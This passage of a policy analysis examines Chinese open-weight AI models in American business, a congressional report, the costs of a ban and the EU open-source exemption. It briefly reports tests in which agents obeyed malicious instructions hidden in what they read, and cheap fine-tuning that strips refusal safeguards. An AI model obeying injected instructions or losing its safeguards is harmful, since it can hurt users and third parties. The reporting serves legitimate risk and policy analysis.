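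They published their report on 20 November. House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the inquiry also examined whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The report makes five main findings:

| Finding | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Chinese models are already common in American business but hard to track | 41% of a year's downloads from the leading open-model library |
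| Cost, flexibility and near-frontier ability drive adoption | The best American open model came tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones |
| Much of China's progress comes from American models | The September accusations against six developers |
| China uses open models to make other countries dependent | State investment, subsidised computing and stricter new licences |
| The security risks are growing | Zhipu's newest model can build complete tools for breaking into software |

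Bot Mutiny gives the download and ranking figures. It reports finding no allegation, in the roughly 20 pages reviewed, that any of the three companies had broken the law. The chairmen describe the companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive". All three are large, so the inquiry gives little direct evidence about small firms.

The problem looks smaller in the companies' evidence than in the chairmen's foreword. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had no agreement with a Chinese developer and had not paid one. According to IANS, the committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that none of the companies immediately answered The Record's request for comment.

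The chairmen compare the models with telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which many small and rural carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once, which suggests that software is usually much easier to replace than equipment on thousands of towers. But the chairmen are right that a model is harder to find, because anyone can download it, adapt it and sell it under another name, as Cursor did with Kimi.

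Their 12 recommendations include a national programme to build American open-weight models and regular government testing of Chinese ones. They would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would help small firms that buy AI software, because they often can't tell which model it uses. Sellers would have to keep the list up to date, but a small supplier with two or three models could do this in a spreadsheet.

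### How risky are Chinese models for the firms that use them?

**Censorship.** CAISI tested several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party claims four times as often as the American models it compared them with. This matters much less for software that sorts invoices than for a news service or a school. In the finance tests described earlier, political filters blocked only 0.08% of attempts. Fine-tuning can also reduce the bias, as Perplexity did with R1.

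**Security of the firm's own product.** CAISI also tested whether agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey them, on average, as those built on leading American models. This is a serious weakness in, say, an agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds, though a firm can limit the damage by having a person approve each refund. The tested models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better or worse.

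Bot Mutiny reports that the chairmen also cite research that found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A firm whose ordinary work never involves such requests may have little to fear, but it should check code from any model for flaws.

**Use by attackers.** In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. By September, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had rated Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. An American developer judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, a closed American model that was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

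The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But a five-month gap is within the British institute's earlier estimate of four to seven months. The chairmen also report that cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's model on dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6% would cost about $4,400. OpenAI's researchers had done much the same to the company's own gpt-oss, so weak safeguards are a problem with open weights generally.

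The chairmen's example from South Korea also involves attackers. Several banks and other financial institutions were breached in late September and early October, and the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. An American accounting firm would not prevent such an attack by giving up DeepSeek, because the criminal could still download the weights. The case supports better security and perhaps limits on publishing dangerous models, but it is a poor argument against ordinary businesses using those already public.

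**Dependence.** A firm can keep running the weights it has, but it can't make a Chinese laboratory publish the next version or keep the same licence. This risk seems more likely to affect a typical small firm than censorship or a hidden flaw.

### What would a ban cost a small firm?

Chinese developers supply about 83% of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, and open models handled 78% of all its tokens in late November 2026. A complete ban on Chinese open models would therefore affect roughly 65% of OpenRouter's traffic. It would also leave firms with older technology, because by Raschka's count the best American open model trailed closed models at release by nearly four months more than Moonshot's best did.

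The extra cost depends on what a firm uses instead. The table applies Nagle and Yue's 2025 average price difference of $1.63 per million tokens to the two small firms in the earlier examples.

| Firm | Tokens a month | Extra cost with a similarly priced American open model | Extra cost with a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support desk with 500 cases a day | 30 million | None | $49 a month |
| Ten-person start-up with a busy agent | 26 billion | None | About $42,000 a month |

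Prices have changed since, but closed models still cost far more per token. Both firms would also have to test and adjust a replacement. For the support desk, two weeks of an engineer's time at $12,000 a month would cost about $6,000, as much as the difference in token prices over ten years. If the start-up's model were as deeply embedded as DoorDash's hardest case, the start-up would need six months of one engineer's time, which would cost $72,000. A long transition period would help small firms a great deal, because they could make the change during work they had already planned.

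*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who warn that such measures would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they are probably right about heavy users. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) notes that many companies prefer Chinese models because they are cheaper, even though American models are more powerful.

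The form of the ban would also matter. Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban on files anyone can download would be almost impossible to enforce. The government could more easily stop cloud companies and inference providers from offering the models. That would hurt small firms most, because they usually rent access to hosted models, while a large company can run its own copy.

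Even a ban on doing business with Chinese developers would affect some models more than others. A large American host would have to stop selling access to Kimi K3, because that requires an agreement with Moonshot. It might still be able to host DeepSeek's weights, which requires no agreement. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when its GLM-5.2 helped drive the growth of open-weight spending on Vercel, although Axios reports that adding laboratories to the list would effectively cut off American access without a licence.

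The chairmen's narrower proposal would not affect most small firms, but it might bar a firm that makes control software for water companies from using Chinese models for that work. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open also forbids use in critical infrastructure. The firm could still use gpt-oss or Muse Glimmer, which have permissive licences, or rent a closed model.

### The European exemption for open-source models

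The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to document each model for regulators, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A company that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use, is exempt from the first two requirements.

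The exemption saves the developer work but may leave a small firm with less information. A firm that builds on a closed model has a legal right to documentation about the model's abilities and limits. With an exempt open model, it gets whatever the developer chose to publish. If a hospital or bank it sells to asks detailed questions, the firm may have to do more of its own testing.

Developers can lose the exemption in two main ways, the first of which is through the licence. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that limit use to research, set a maximum number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for certain uses. The licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require some companies to negotiate an agreement, so they probably don't qualify. A model under Apache 2.0 would meet this condition.

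The second is through size. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the exemption doesn't cover such models. By the formula used earlier for training costs, Muse Spark Open would pass this threshold at about 40 trillion tokens of training data, an amount within reach of a company like Meta.

A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model rarely takes on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if its own training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If it can't find out how much that was, it can use a third of 10²³ operations as the threshold, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses a systemic risk. A firm would have to run the $11 LoRA job described earlier about 6,800 times, for about $75,000, to reach the lower of these thresholds.

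Cursor would be over the limit, since it says it did most of the computing behind Composer 2 itself. Even then, a company over the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

Separate rules apply to finished products. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants or deciding on loans may have extensive duties because of that use, whether the model inside is open or closed, and even if the firm hasn't modified it. For most small firms in sensitive industries, these product rules will require far more work than the rules for models.

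### Do exemptions persuade developers to open their models?

*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, by Qiu, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), analyses this kind of rule mathematically. A "generalist" develops a general-purpose model and decides how openly to release it. A "specialist" then decides how much effort to spend fine-tuning it for a particular field. The regulator sets how open a model must be to count as open source, and the penalty the generalist pays if its model falls short. When open-source developers are exempt from certain duties, the cost of those duties to other developers works like this penalty.

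They find that the model's initial performance determines whether the regulator can significantly affect the generalist's release decision by raising the penalty or has to change the definition of open source. A single rule for all models may therefore work well for some and do nothing for others.

In the earlier example of the release inequality, a laboratory needed a gain of $4.9 million to justify releasing a small model and $40 million for its best one. If the European exemption saved a developer $2 million in paperwork (an invented figure), it would cover about 41% of the first amount but only 5% of the second. The exemption might encourage more small open models, which suit small firms' budgets, but it would do little to persuade a laboratory to release its best model.

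A strict definition can also backfire. A developer willing to publish its weights but not its training data gets no reward for publishing the weights if the exemption requires both. A loose definition would reward releases that outsiders can't fully inspect. Qiu and colleagues' analysis is theoretical, so it can help a regulator think about this choice but can't show how strict Europe's definition should be.

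### China's support for open models, and its limits

China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China. The committees also quote researchers at a state academy who describe a strategy of exporting cheap products that users find hard to leave. Chinese developers lose a lot of money and stay in business partly through state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

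Exports are only part of China's plan for open models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* argues that open models let Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI cheaply, which produces data that developers can use to improve the models. American advocates hope open models will do something similar for specialised industries at home. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* cautions that China's open models come from a wide range of companies with different strategies, and that it is uncertain whether those strategies will pay off.

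Beijing may eventually restrict what Chinese laboratories publish. Jason Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, says Chinese authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to some of the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Jamestown Foundation sees signs of a tiered system, and Fedasiuk expects in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) that the most powerful models will not remain free to download.

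American policy could have a similar effect. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas, according to The Business Times. With steady releases, a laboratory's newest model is on average half an interval old, so a 12-month interval would make Moonshot's about three months older. Small firms might therefore end up with weaker open models even if no government bans one, although other laboratories could fill some of the gap.

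### Other ways to help smaller firms

American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* compares open and closed releases by how much access, privacy, customisation and control they give users, and at what cost. The same questions help in judging measures that don't depend on a laboratory releasing its own models:

| Measure | Cost | Firm's control | Data privacy | Misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
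| API credits | Rises with every firm and token | Low | The supplier receives the data | Low, because the supplier can close an account |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Low for small jobs | Moderate, but the tuned model stays with the supplier | The supplier also receives the training examples | Moderate, because training can weaken safeguards |
| Guaranteed notice before retirement | Low | Low, though the firm has time to plan | No change | Almost none |
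| Public computing power | High | High, if the firm can bring its own model | Depends on who runs the machines | Low to moderate, if the operator checks users |
| Publicly funded open models | High at first, then shared by all users | High | High, if the firm runs the model itself | Permanent, as with any open release |

**API credits** are the quickest option to arrange. A firm can start using the best closed model the same day, without a server or an engineer. But when the credits run out, the firm has to pay full price or rebuild its product. Credits also tend to benefit the company that issues them, because firms learn its tools and formats. A government could reduce that problem by letting firms spend the credits with any provider, including those that host open models.

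**Hosted fine-tuning** suits a firm with good examples of its own work and no need to keep its data in-house. The developer keeps its weights private and can inspect the training data for signs of misuse. Inspection is necessary because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's own service with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The firm loses its tuned model when the developer retires the original, unless the contract provides otherwise.

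**Guaranteed notice** would be cheap and address one of small firms' main complaints about closed models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which is less than the three months assumed earlier for moving a product and much less than DoorDash's six. Keeping one eight-processor server running for four more months would cost a developer about $58,400 per model, excluding staff. A popular model might need many more servers, but its customers would still be paying to use it.

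**Public computing power** gives a firm more freedom, since it can train or run any open model. The EU already offers start-ups and small firms time on public supercomputers through its AI Factories. These machines suit a training project that lasts a few weeks better than a product that has to answer customers at all hours, and a dentist or machine shop wouldn't know how to use them. A lack of computing power also rarely holds up a small fine-tuning project, so a grant to prepare and check 10,000 good examples would often help more.

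**Publicly funded open models** could serve fields and languages that companies neglect. They can also come with the training data and code that most commercial releases lack, and a public developer can filter out dangerous material before training. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models, mainly for science.

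Here is roughly what $15 million would buy with the prices used earlier:

| Use of the money | What it buys |
|---|---|
| Credits for a $50 frontier model | A year's use for about 830 firms with 30 million tokens a month each |
| Credits for a $5 open-weight model | The same for about 8,300 firms |
| Public computing power | About 685 processors for a year |
| A public model with 70 billion parameters | One training run, without salaries or failed attempts |

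The public model is the only one of these that an unlimited number of firms could use, though each would still have to pay to run it. It would be poor value if it were no better than a model already available to download. Adapting an existing open model to a neglected field costs far less than training one from scratch. A government would get more for its money by doing this and publishing the training examples, so that others could repeat the work on newer models.

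Hsu argues that the United States and its allies should answer China by publishing better open models on a dependable schedule, so that firms know the next one is coming. A schedule would matter more to a small firm than a single impressive release, because open models are only about four months behind closed ones and a public model that nobody updated would probably be out of date within a year.
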